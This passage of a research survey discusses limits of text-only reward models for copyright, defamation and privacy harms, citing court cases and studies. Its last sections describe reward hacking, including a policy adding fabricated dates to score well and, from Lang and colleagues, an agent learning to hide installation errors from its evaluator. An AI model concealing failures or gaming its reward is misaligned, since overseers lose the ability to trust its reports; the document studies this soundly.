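For prose, *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright defences, measures similarity of meaning. It represents passages as vectors and flags a pair when their similarity exceeds 0.625. This threshold is the mean similarity between passages from two different collections, plus 3.09 standard deviations. If similarities follow a normal distribution, about one unrelated pair in 1,000 will exceed it, so a search that compares an answer with a million unrelated passages would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Two historians' independent accounts of the same battle would also be more alike than two random passages, and so more likely to be flagged. *CopyShield* accordingly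 treats the threshold as a screening rule and "not a legal determination".

An LLM judge can compare two passages on features such as plot and character, but something else must first find the earlier passage. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten such judges, using criteria from EU copyright law. They were reliable when the similarity was very high or very low, but less reliable on borderline cases, where they are most likely to be needed. The researchers wrote the test pairs themselves, so the results do not show that a court would agree with the scores.

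### Recognizing a famous work from memory

A reward model can't search an index of existing texts, but it may have memorized some of the texts that a policy copies. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models short passages from 20 best-selling English novels and asked for the title and author. GPT-4o named both correctly for 92.3% of the original passages, and for 69.4% after machine translation into six languages in which nobody had published a translation of the books. An exact search of the English originals would have missed the translated passages, so a model's memory can recognize passages from famous books that such a search would not find.

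This task, however, tests whether a model can recognize a book, which is easier than recognizing copied wording. Hiding the one character name in each English passage lowered the models' average accuracy from 63.8% to 33.6%, while shuffling the words lowered it only moderately. A new parody would contain the same names, so a reward model that relied on them might penalize it as heavily as a copy. Supplying the hidden name depends more on remembering the text itself, and even GPT-4o did this correctly only 38.6% of the time.

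Copying from obscure works is much harder to detect. The models' accuracy in identifying books published in 2024, which they had probably not seen in training, was close to zero. *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models* (2023) found that verbatim memorization rises with a book's popularity. A reward model is therefore more likely to recognize *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which anyone may copy, than a recent story by a little-known author. It may also mistake original writing for a popular book and penalize it, since 61% of the wrong answers in *OWL* named another popular book.

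The policy may also have memorized texts that the reward model has not. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 supplied the hidden name 8.5% of the time, and the 405-billion-parameter version did so 33.1% of the time. If a developer uses a reward model of the smaller size to train a policy of the larger size, the policy could reproduce many passages that the reward model has not memorized.

A language model may have memorized text to which it assigns unusually high probability. A scorer could use this as a clue to copying, though a weak one, because stock phrases are probable too. Aerni and colleagues measured the perplexity of 50-character strings, which is lower for more predictable text. The median was 282 for strings that occurred on the web and 370 for strings that did not.

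### When a match is harmless

A perfect index could show that 200 words of an answer match an essay, but not whether copying them does harm. That depends on other facts and, in part, on legal judgements.

| What else is true | Likely verdict under US law |
|---|---|
| The essay's copyright has expired | Anyone may copy it, though hiding the source could still be plagiarism |
| The licence allows reuse with credit, and the answer gives credit | Permitted |
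| The licence allows reuse with credit, and the answer gives none | Breach of the licence |
| The answer quotes the words in order to criticize them | Probably fair use |
| The answer spares readers from buying the essay | Probably infringement |

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) notes that an infringing copy must be substantially similar to the protected elements of a work. Copyright protects original expression but not ideas, so a passage can repeat every fact and argument in a work without infringing.

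Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, is the hardest of these questions to automate. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the four factors courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copy takes, and the effect on its market. An answer may reveal something about its purpose, but the share taken depends on the length of the original, and the market effect depends on what people would otherwise have bought. Google Books is allowed to display parts of books in copyright partly because it shows only a small share of each one and serves people who are searching the books rather than reading them in full. An app that displayed the same words as a substitute for the book could infringe.

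Some of these facts can change. In *Golan v. Holder* (2012), the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to restore copyright to works in the public domain, so a passage that was free to copy one year might not be the next. Any credit given must also be correct, and checking it takes another lookup. Aerni and colleagues found that chatbots reproduced real quotations but sometimes attributed them to the wrong source or to none.

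### Showing labellers the closest text

Ordinary human feedback can make copying worse. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to read out a Harry Potter book verbatim. If labellers rate answers only by how well they follow instructions, reciting the whole book earns the highest reward.

The proposed remedy adds a question to the labelling task. Besides rating an answer, the labeller sees the closest copyrighted text and flags the answer if it is not sufficiently transformative, meaning that it adds too little that is new. A reward function trained on both the ratings and the flags would favour answers that are helpful and stay within fair use.

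Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no certifiable guarantee and that the reward could still be misspecified. They add that information relevant to fair use, such as how people will use the output, may be missing, and that legal scholars do not think an algorithm can replace a judgement about fair use. Strict filters can also block parody, commentary and factual material that the law allows.

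Someone also has to find the closest text first, which is hard when the match is only a near copy, and that text is used only during labelling. The reward model could learn that reciting a bestseller is bad, but it could not recognise that a new answer matches a blog post no labeller ever saw. To catch such a match, the developer would have to run the search during training and include the closest text in the reward model's input.

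### Training against verbatim output

Chen and colleagues trained language models to prefer paraphrases to text that they had memorized. They took a million documents from the Pile, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each, and compared its next 32 tokens with the real ones. The 16,000 passages that the model continued most accurately became the rejected texts, and another language model wrote a paraphrase of each to serve as the preferred text. If $c$ is the memorized passage and $d$ the paraphrase, the training loss is

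$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(d)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(d)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and $\beta$ is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the change in a text's log probability, multiplied by $\beta$, in place of a reward model's score. The method is called direct preference optimization and needs no separate reward model.

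The table's web and book columns give the percentage of test passages for which the model's continuation matched more than half of the real continuation. The creative column gives the percentage of 11-grams in stories, poems and speeches that occur in the Pile. The last column gives the percentage of public-domain books and poems that the model could quote on request. Tulu 3 is a chat model built on Llama 3.1.

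| Model | Web | Books | Creative | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama, trained to forget the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Tulu with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying off | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Tulu with switchable ParaPO, copying on | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

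Training a model to forget particular books reduced copying from those books but had little effect on copying in its creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying everywhere, including from books that were not in its training pairs. It needed rejected texts that the model had memorized; with random passages instead, Llama's book score fell only to 12.6.

The policy seems to have learned to avoid text that it already rated as highly probable. When Chen and colleagues measured the probabilities of passages held out of training, the most probable passages tended to lose the most probability. This is encouraging because the policy can use its own memory to detect copying as it writes, without an index. A separate reward model might not be able to do this, because it has its own weights and may have memorized different texts.

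Recognizing a memorized passage does not establish whether copying it is allowed. ParaPO almost eliminated Llama's ability to quote famous public-domain works, where copying is harmless and often what the user wants. To restore this ability, Chen and colleagues trained a version that follows an instruction to allow or avoid copying, but someone still has to decide when to avoid it. With this training, Tulu kept nearly all its ability to quote when copying was allowed. When told to avoid copying, it reproduced much less web text, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9.

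The improvement came mainly from breaking up long runs of copied text. The share of 5-grams found in the Pile barely changed, which suggests that the trained model begins a memorized passage and then departs from it. Such output would pass an exact-match test even if it were a close paraphrase. Chen and colleagues note that their method does not target copied events, characters or style, and they tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

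### Memorized books and the courts

Larger models have memorized some books almost completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that, for some books, including popular novels still in copyright, Llama 3 models had memorized about ten times as much as the researchers' worst-case estimates. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered large portions of copyrighted material from all four commercial models it tested. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers recovered at least 94% of the text of four books, two of them in copyright. These are extreme cases, since most of their attempts on books in copyright recovered 10% or less. But they show how much a policy may be able to recite.

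Courts disagree about whether such a model is itself a copy. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It held that memorizing the lyrics in the model's weights was a reproduction under German law, and that outputting them through the chatbot was a further infringement. The same month, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images, the High Court in London held that an image-generating model did not store copies of its training images.

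The Munich court extended its approach in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026), the court found four infringements: copying the songs for training, memorizing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work without keeping every detail. It applied US law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Suno must also pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026).

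These rulings limit what a reward can achieve even if it detects every copied passage. Training on rewards changes which texts a policy is likely to produce, but Chen and colleagues found signs that the memorized text remained in the weights afterwards, since their switchable model could still recite it. A developer whose model never reproduces a protected work may avoid liability under the London court's view, but may still be liable for the copy in the weights under the Munich court's.

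## Defamation and privacy

Defamation and breaches of privacy both depend on whether a statement is true, but in opposite ways. Suppose a policy writes, "Colin Arkwell, a bus driver in Norwich, is in treatment for alcoholism." This may defame Arkwell if it is false and breach his privacy if it is true. A text-only reward model receives the same sentence in both cases.

### The elements of defamation

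The details vary by country, but defamation is roughly a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware decision about Google's AI products, Adams (2026) lists five elements. The statement must be damaging in character, reach a third party, refer to the plaintiff, have a damaging meaning that the third party would understand, and cause injury.

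US law also requires fault. If the plaintiff is a private person, carelessness about the truth can be enough. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, even if they bore no ill will.

| Element | What the text can show | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to reputation | An accusation of crime, dishonesty or misconduct | Occasionally, a meaning that only locals would understand |
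| An identifiable person | A name, job or town | Which bearer of the name is meant |
| Publication | The policy's answer to a user | Whether the user is the person accused, and who else received the claim |
| Falsity | Contradictions | What really happened |
| Fault | Very little | What the developer knew, and when |
| Injury | How serious the accusation is | What it cost the person |

Most of these elements depend at least partly on facts that a text-only reward model does not receive.

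A public record can seem to confirm a false accusation when people share a name. Suppose an output says that a bus driver named Colin Arkwell was convicted of fraud. A court did once convict a Colin Arkwell of fraud, but 20 people in the country have that name. Without other information, the chance that the driver is the convicted man is 5%. If the record places the convicted man in Norwich, and the driver is one of two Colin Arkwells who live there, the chance rises to 50%. A search for the name and the crime would find the conviction whether or not the driver is the convicted man.

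### Two publishers and a scam warning

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a Munich publisher's name plus the German word for "scam". That search produced an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from search results. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, listed features of the supposed scam, and gave advice to victims.

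LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment, describes the Overviews' claims about this publisher and a subsidiary. These included claims that the companies lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, changed names to avoid being traced, and demanded payment from people who had already paid. The publishers argued that the Overviews had mixed them up with other companies. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about one of those other companies, and it did not mention the publishers.

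On 28 May 2026, the court issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims. It held that the Overviews were Google's own statements because they drew conclusions in new words and included a connection that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the links. The court replied that an Overview is understandable without the links, and that a speaker is still responsible for a claim that readers could disprove.

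The court also noted that Google could at least have compared the Overview with its source pages. A reward model could do the same if its input included those pages. It could then detect that the pages did not connect the publishers with the dubious firms, without investigating any of the businesses. This is the faithfulness check described earlier for summaries.

An Overview can summarize its sources faithfully and still be false. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that they had no ties to the firms in question, and Google offered no specific evidence against it. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court found that reviews by unknown users did not establish the truth of the accusations, so an Overview that faithfully summarized the reviews could still have been unlawful.

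Much of the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof. When a factual claim is seriously damaging, German law requires the speaker to show that it is true, and Google could not. The court considered the Overviews' claim that the publishers worked with a debt-collection company less damaging, so the publishers had to show that it was false. That part of their case failed because their sworn statement did not cover the claim. A developer who used the judgment as training data would therefore have to be careful with the labels, because claims the court treated as false may only be unproven, and the one it allowed may still be false.

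The court classed "known for dubious business practices" as mainly an opinion, which cannot be true or false. It banned the statement anyway because the opinion rested on false factual claims, chiefly the supposed connection with the other firms. A reward model that ignored opinions would have missed this statement, but penalizing all harsh opinions would suppress ordinary criticism.

Google's later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. Such a warning has to mention both the publisher and the other firm's reputation, so a reward model that scores by topic might score the correction as low as the original error.

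Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal court appears to have ruled as of early December 2026.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a US filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made about him between August and October of that year. One was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Others described abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Four were claims that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck says that the AI made up all 22 statements, along with sources for them. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

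Several of the statements are about accusations. A claim that two women have accused a man of harassment is true if they made the accusation, even if he is innocent, so checking it means looking for evidence of the accusations as well as the conduct.

Agreement between AI systems is weak evidence that a claim about a person is true. Starbuck had previously sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He later dropped that case. If two companies' models can produce the same false claim about a person, a reward model may also rate that claim as plausible.

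On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the suit. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and asks only whether he could conceivably win. Adams therefore did not find that the statements were false or that Google was liable. Google had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so that question remains open. The case can now move to discovery, in which the two sides exchange evidence. There is no report of an appeal.

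Google had relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case that OpenAI won. Adams distinguished it because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, with evidence about which warnings OpenAI had shown the user and how he had received the statement. In Starbuck's case, the complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and the court could not tell what Google had shown to whom. A warning in a chatbot's interface is often outside the answer, so a text-only reward model would not receive it either.

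Starbuck cites the AI's own output as evidence. He alleges that it admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and to having a bias engineered against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on a system he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams allowed both allegations to stand for now because they might be true. The wording of the AI's output can't establish whether they are. Google's logs could show how many people received the statements, and its engineering records might show whether anyone designed such a bias.

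### What the developer already knew

Fault depends partly on what the defendant knew, so it can differ between identical outputs. Starbuck says that Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the false claims and the responsible staff ignored them, that would help him prove actual malice, which would be harder to prove for an identical answer given before the letters. The contents of the letters are not yet before the court.

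James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a similar case in Illinois. He says that an AI Overview described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say so. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he complained to Google that month and that, according to his court complaint, another Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. His allegations are unproven, but a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October.

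A defamatory claim may differ from a lawful one by very few words. Keene's complaint alleges that an Overview said he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene objects that he was never charged with a weapons offence. A reward model that had learned the general outline of his life might give the sentence a good score despite the word "weapons".

A developer already has complaints like these and could use them as a source of facts. For example, it could add the record "Keene disputes that he is serving a life sentence" to the reward model's input whenever an answer mentions Keene. It would have to match records to answers by meaning, since the wording varies between answers. Someone would also have to investigate each complaint, because people sometimes complain about reports that are true.

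### When a true statement breaches privacy

Truth usually protects a speaker accused of defamation. The Munich court noted that people must generally tolerate true statements of fact, even damaging ones. Privacy law covers many of the exceptions. In much of the United States, someone who publicizes another person's private matters can be liable even if the statement is true, provided that the disclosure would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate interest in it.

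Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), is the best-known account of when a disclosure is improper. It defines privacy as information flowing according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than as secrecy. To describe a flow, we need to know whom the information is about, what kind of information it is, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms, such as medical confidence, consent or a legal duty to report.

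The claim about Arkwell's treatment, assuming it is true, could travel in several ways.

| Sender | Recipient | Terms | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkwell's doctor | A specialist who is treating him | Medical confidence | Proper |
| Arkwell's doctor | A curious neighbour | None | Breach |
| Arkwell | A close friend | Trust | Proper |
| The friend | A newspaper | Broken trust | Breach |
| Arkwell | Readers of his memoir | His own choice to publish | Proper |

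The person and the kind of information are the same in every row. A reward model can nearly always find these two in the answer, but it may have to guess the rest. A user who writes "I'm his specialist" may be lying. The answer might also read the same whether the policy learned about the treatment from Arkwell's memoir or from a stolen medical file. Repeating it is probably harmless in the first case, but spreads the breach in the second.

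Even a full description of a flow does not settle every case, because people disagree about norms. Some would say a bus company is entitled to know about a driver's alcoholism. Others would say it should find out only from Arkwell, or only if his driving is affected. This disagreement is about a standard, not a missing fact, so a search cannot resolve it.

### Teaching models to keep information in context

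Researchers have mostly tested contextual integrity on AI agents that read a user's files and send messages on the user's behalf. Judging these agents is easier in one respect than judging a chatbot's statements about strangers, because the agent's input usually shows where the information came from and who will receive it.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, had models identify each flow of information in a task and judge whether it was appropriate before acting. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark of such tasks, this reduced the leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% for GPT-4o and from 36.1% to 7.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The method added no facts about the people involved, so the models must have been able to recognize many leaks from text they already had. Risks were substantially higher when the researchers turned the benchmark into live exchanges between agents and tools.

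Training can have a similar effect. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models on only about 700 synthetic examples. Each example listed the details that the task required and the details that the model should withhold. The reward was the share of required details that the answer included, minus the share of forbidden details. An answer with all four required details and one of two forbidden ones would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The trained models disclosed less information that they should have withheld, without getting worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens.

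That reward was not text-only, since it used the lists to determine which disclosures were appropriate and did not have to infer the norms from the conversation. The human annotations in the earlier PrivacyAlign experiment helped in the same way.

### Harmful whether true or false

If a claim about Arkwell's alcoholism defames him when it is false and violates his privacy when it is true, a reward model can penalize the claim without checking whether it is true. Then $h(x, y, w)$ equals 1 in nearly every possible world, so the harm is close to text-determined, although the text doesn't show which kind of harm it is.

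To see when this argument works, let $t$ be the probability that a damaging claim is true, given the text and the reward model's stored knowledge. Let $a$ be the probability that making the claim is acceptable if it is true. If we count every false claim as harmful, the claim is harmless only when it is both true and acceptable, so the probability of harm is

$$p = 1 - ta.$$

The value of $a$ might be 0.05 for an intimate claim about a private person and 0.95 for a claim that a councillor took bribes, since voters have good reason to want to know about the bribes. The table gives $p$ for both claims.

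| Probability that the claim is true | Bus driver's alcoholism ($a$ = 0.05) | Councillor's bribes ($a$ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.525 |
| 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.145 |

For the bus driver, the probability of harm is above 95% whether or not the claim is true, so a reward model with no knowledge of Arkwell can still be right to score the answer low. For the councillor, the probability of harm depends almost entirely on whether the bribery happened. The argument is therefore strong for claims about the health, sexuality or family life of private people, but weak for accusations of public wrongdoing.

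The values of $a$ are invented, and in practice a reward model has to estimate them, often from facts outside the text. It may have no information about whether Arkwell has spoken publicly about his drinking or agreed to the disclosure. However, a name that the model doesn't recognize from training probably belongs to a private person, because few texts mention such people.

Name recognition fails as a clue for people who are public figures only locally. The reward model may be no more likely to recognise a town councillor's name than a bus driver's, although residents have every right to discuss the councillor's conduct. The answer may mention the office, as in "Councillor Hale", but it may refer to a school governor or the owner of a large local rental company by name alone.

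Anyone who has to repair the harm also still needs to know which kind occurred. Arkwell may want a public correction if the claim about him is false, but if it is true, a correction would be a lie and any announcement would draw attention to his illness. A low score can discourage the answer during training, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about an answer that has already reached users.

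### What a broad penalty suppresses

Extending the penalty to every damaging claim about a named person would also penalize many harmless answers. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers that contain such claims. In 100, the claim is an intimate one about a private person, and 97 of these answers are harmful. The other 900 concern crimes, court cases or conduct in public office, and 90 of these are harmful.

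| Penalty applies to | Harmful answers caught (of 187) | Acceptable answers penalized (of 813) |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate claims about private people | 97 | 3 |
| All damaging claims about named people | 187 | 813 |

The broad penalty catches 90 more harmful answers but also penalizes 810 more acceptable ones, which would include accurate answers about politicians' convictions, companies' safety records and journalists' investigations. A policy trained this way might refuse to explain why a minister resigned. People with the most to hide would benefit most, since accurate reports of wrongdoing are damaging by nature.

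Court records are particularly hard to judge because they can be both intimate and public. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not make a broadcaster liable for accurately reporting a rape victim's name from public court records. Many people would still think it wrong for a chatbot to volunteer the name. European law gives more weight to the person concerned. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court held that Google could be required to remove links to old, lawfully published newspaper notices about a man's debts from search results for his name. An answer about a conviction may therefore be acceptable in one country but unlawful in another, or become improper many years after the trial.

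The penalty can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a woman asks for help with a statement to a court about her husband's violence. A good answer has to include a damaging, intimate accusation against an identifiable private person, and the reward model can't establish whether it is true. But the policy is only returning her own account to her, for a purpose she chose. A reward model can recognize this from the conversation if its training labels take into account who supplied the information, who receives it and why. If labellers reject all accusations against named people, the reward model will learn to penalize the help she needs.

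Some answers can avoid the problem by attributing the claim. "A local newspaper reported in March that the police were investigating Councillor Hale" is more careful than "Hale took bribes", and a reader can check it. Attribution makes an answer safer only if the source exists and contains the claim. According to Keene's complaint, the Overview about his life sentence was attributed to Wikipedia, so a reward model that simply favoured attributed claims would have scored the error higher than the same error without attribution.

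### Why search helps less with people

A reward that checks claims against web pages works best when true claims leave public traces. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a search never finds support for a false one. If the claim is about a council vote, a search might find support 90% of the time when it is true. Finding nothing then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 50% to

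$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If the claim is about Arkwell's treatment, a search might find support only 5% of the time when it is true. Finding nothing then leaves the probability at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5} \approx 49\%.$$

The search provides almost no evidence about whether the claim about Arkwell is true, because private information is usually missing from the web whether or not it is accurate. If the reward counted unsupported claims as false, it would still penalize this one. That is probably the right result, but the reason for it would have little to do with the evidence.

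Finding a page that supports a claim can also be misleading, because the page may be about someone else with the same name or may repeat a rumour. The Munich court pointed out that review sites do not verify what customers post unless someone reports a problem. Two pages may also have copied the same false story, so counting pages is a poor substitute for knowing where the story came from.

Rewarding claims that a web search confirms can train a model to disclose private information. If a reward gives points for every claim that the web supports, an answer with Arkwell's real home address scores higher than one with an invented address, and a more accurate fact-checker rewards the disclosure more reliably. Such a reward needs a separate penalty for personal information, even when the information is already online. An address in an old planning application may be public, but combining it with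 Arkwell's workplace and shift times could help a stalker.

Looking somebody up also uses their personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable living people and defines processing to include retrieving and consulting it. LG München I found that the regulation did not apply to its case because the plaintiffs were companies, but it would cover Arkwell. A developer would need a legal basis for the searches, and the regulation sets stricter conditions for data about health and criminal convictions.

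The scale of training makes this concern harder to dismiss. If a policy writes a million answers during training, 1% of them make claims about private people, and the checker runs three searches on each of those answers, it will run 30,000 searches about private people. A query such as "Colin Arkwell Norwich alcoholism" also sends the claim to the search provider, which may store it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the check creates a new flow of information, to a company that had no part in Arkwell's treatment. If the developer hosted the search index, the query would stay in-house, but the index would hold personal data about many people who never agreed to it.

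## What training does with harms the reward cannot see

A detector that makes 20 errors in 100 claims may be good enough if that rate holds. But training a policy on the detector's scores changes the rate, because the policy's answers shift towards whatever scores well. The clues that a text-only reward model relies on are often easy for the policy to imitate.

### How a clue disappears

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 claims about local history were false, and using missing dates as a clue cut the detector's errors from 30 to 20. Suppose the reward for a claim is the probability that it is true, given whether it has a date. An undated claim scores 1/3 and a dated one scores 6/7. The policy can therefore raise its reward by adding a date to every undated claim, which takes a few words and no research.

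| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a date | 70 | 100 |
| False claims | 30 | 30 |
| Detector's errors | 20 | 30 |
| Average reward | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Before training, the average reward matched the share of true claims. Afterwards it is 16 points too high, and the detector clears all 30 false claims because they all have dates. The outcome could be worse if the policy makes up the new dates and gets them wrong. The 10 true claims that lacked dates would then become false too, and the detector would miss 40 false claims.

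The penalty for drifting from the earlier copy of the policy slows this but may not prevent it. With the usual form of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the difference in their scores and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Here $d$ is 0.52, and the policy originally dated one false claim in three. It would date 59% of them with a $\beta$ of 0.5, and 99% with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

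*From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general problem as a gap between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on the optimised policy's answers. Accuracy on held-out comparisons may not show this gap. If those comparisons come from the old policy, dates are still a good clue in them, so measured accuracy stays the same while the reward model's errors on new answers grow.

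Developers can correct for part of the shift. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to existing comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's new answers without new data. In the local history example, however, a perfect correction would only lower every claim's score to 0.70. Adding dates would no longer raise the policy's reward, but the reward model still could not identify the 30 false claims.

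Some exploited clues are easy to notice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. A developer who read a few of those answers would probably have spotted the problem. To find any errors in the history claims, the developer would have to look up the dates.

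### What the evaluator sees and believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed what RLHF does when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the policy's actions lead to a sequence of states $\vec{s}$, which might record which programs it installed and which installations failed. The true value of the sequence is its return $G(\vec{s})$, the sum of the rewards for its states.

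The evaluator doesn't see the states, only observations $O(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. From these, the evaluator forms a belief $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid O(\vec{s}))$, which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced the log. When comparing two logs, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher expected return under this belief, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it therefore learns the following observed return, up to a constant:

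$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}\,')\right].$$

The developer wants a policy $\pi$ that maximises $J(\pi)$, its average true return. Training instead maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, its average observed return.

A text-only reward model fits this description well. The observation is the conversation and the answer, the hidden state is everything else, and the belief comes from stored knowledge and clues in the text. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, which favours the evaluator. They leave out cases in which the policy itself reports the outcome, as in "I ran the tests and they all passed".

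### A hidden error message

The paper's main example is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Installing only the driver is worth 1 point, installing both is worth 11, and installing the driver but then failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also use a command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The evaluator rates a hidden failure $r$ points lower than a visible one, so if $r$ is 1, a hidden failure is worth −5.

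After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver installed successfully, just as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. If the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely, the expected return for this log is halfway between 1 and −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options compare as follows.

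| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is best, but training selects hiding them. It does so whenever the evaluator thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$, or 83% here. Even an evaluator who suspected a hidden failure in four out of five such logs would still train the agent to hide its errors.

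Lang and colleagues call the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$ the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. They compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one, and define two ways of going wrong:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$.
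- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy and a lower $J$.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for logging them. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

Overjustification occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which has a true return of 1. But the evaluator suspects that stopping hides a failed CUDA installation, so the observed return is −4.4. Trying CUDA with full logging has a true and observed return of −2.5, so training selects it, even though the installation will probably fail. A chatbot might similarly learn to pad a simple answer with workings and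 sources that the user doesn't need.

### What the theorem establishes

The central theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The trained policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy, which must therefore have more overestimation error, less underestimation error, or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound,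 in which the trained policy's extra evaluation error must be at least as large as its loss in true return. In the installation example, the extra error of 1.5 exceeds the loss of 0.5.

The theorem describes how a bad policy selected by RLHF goes wrong, but it doesn't show that RLHF always selects one. In the first version of the example, an evaluator with more than 83% suspicion would train the agent to log its errors.

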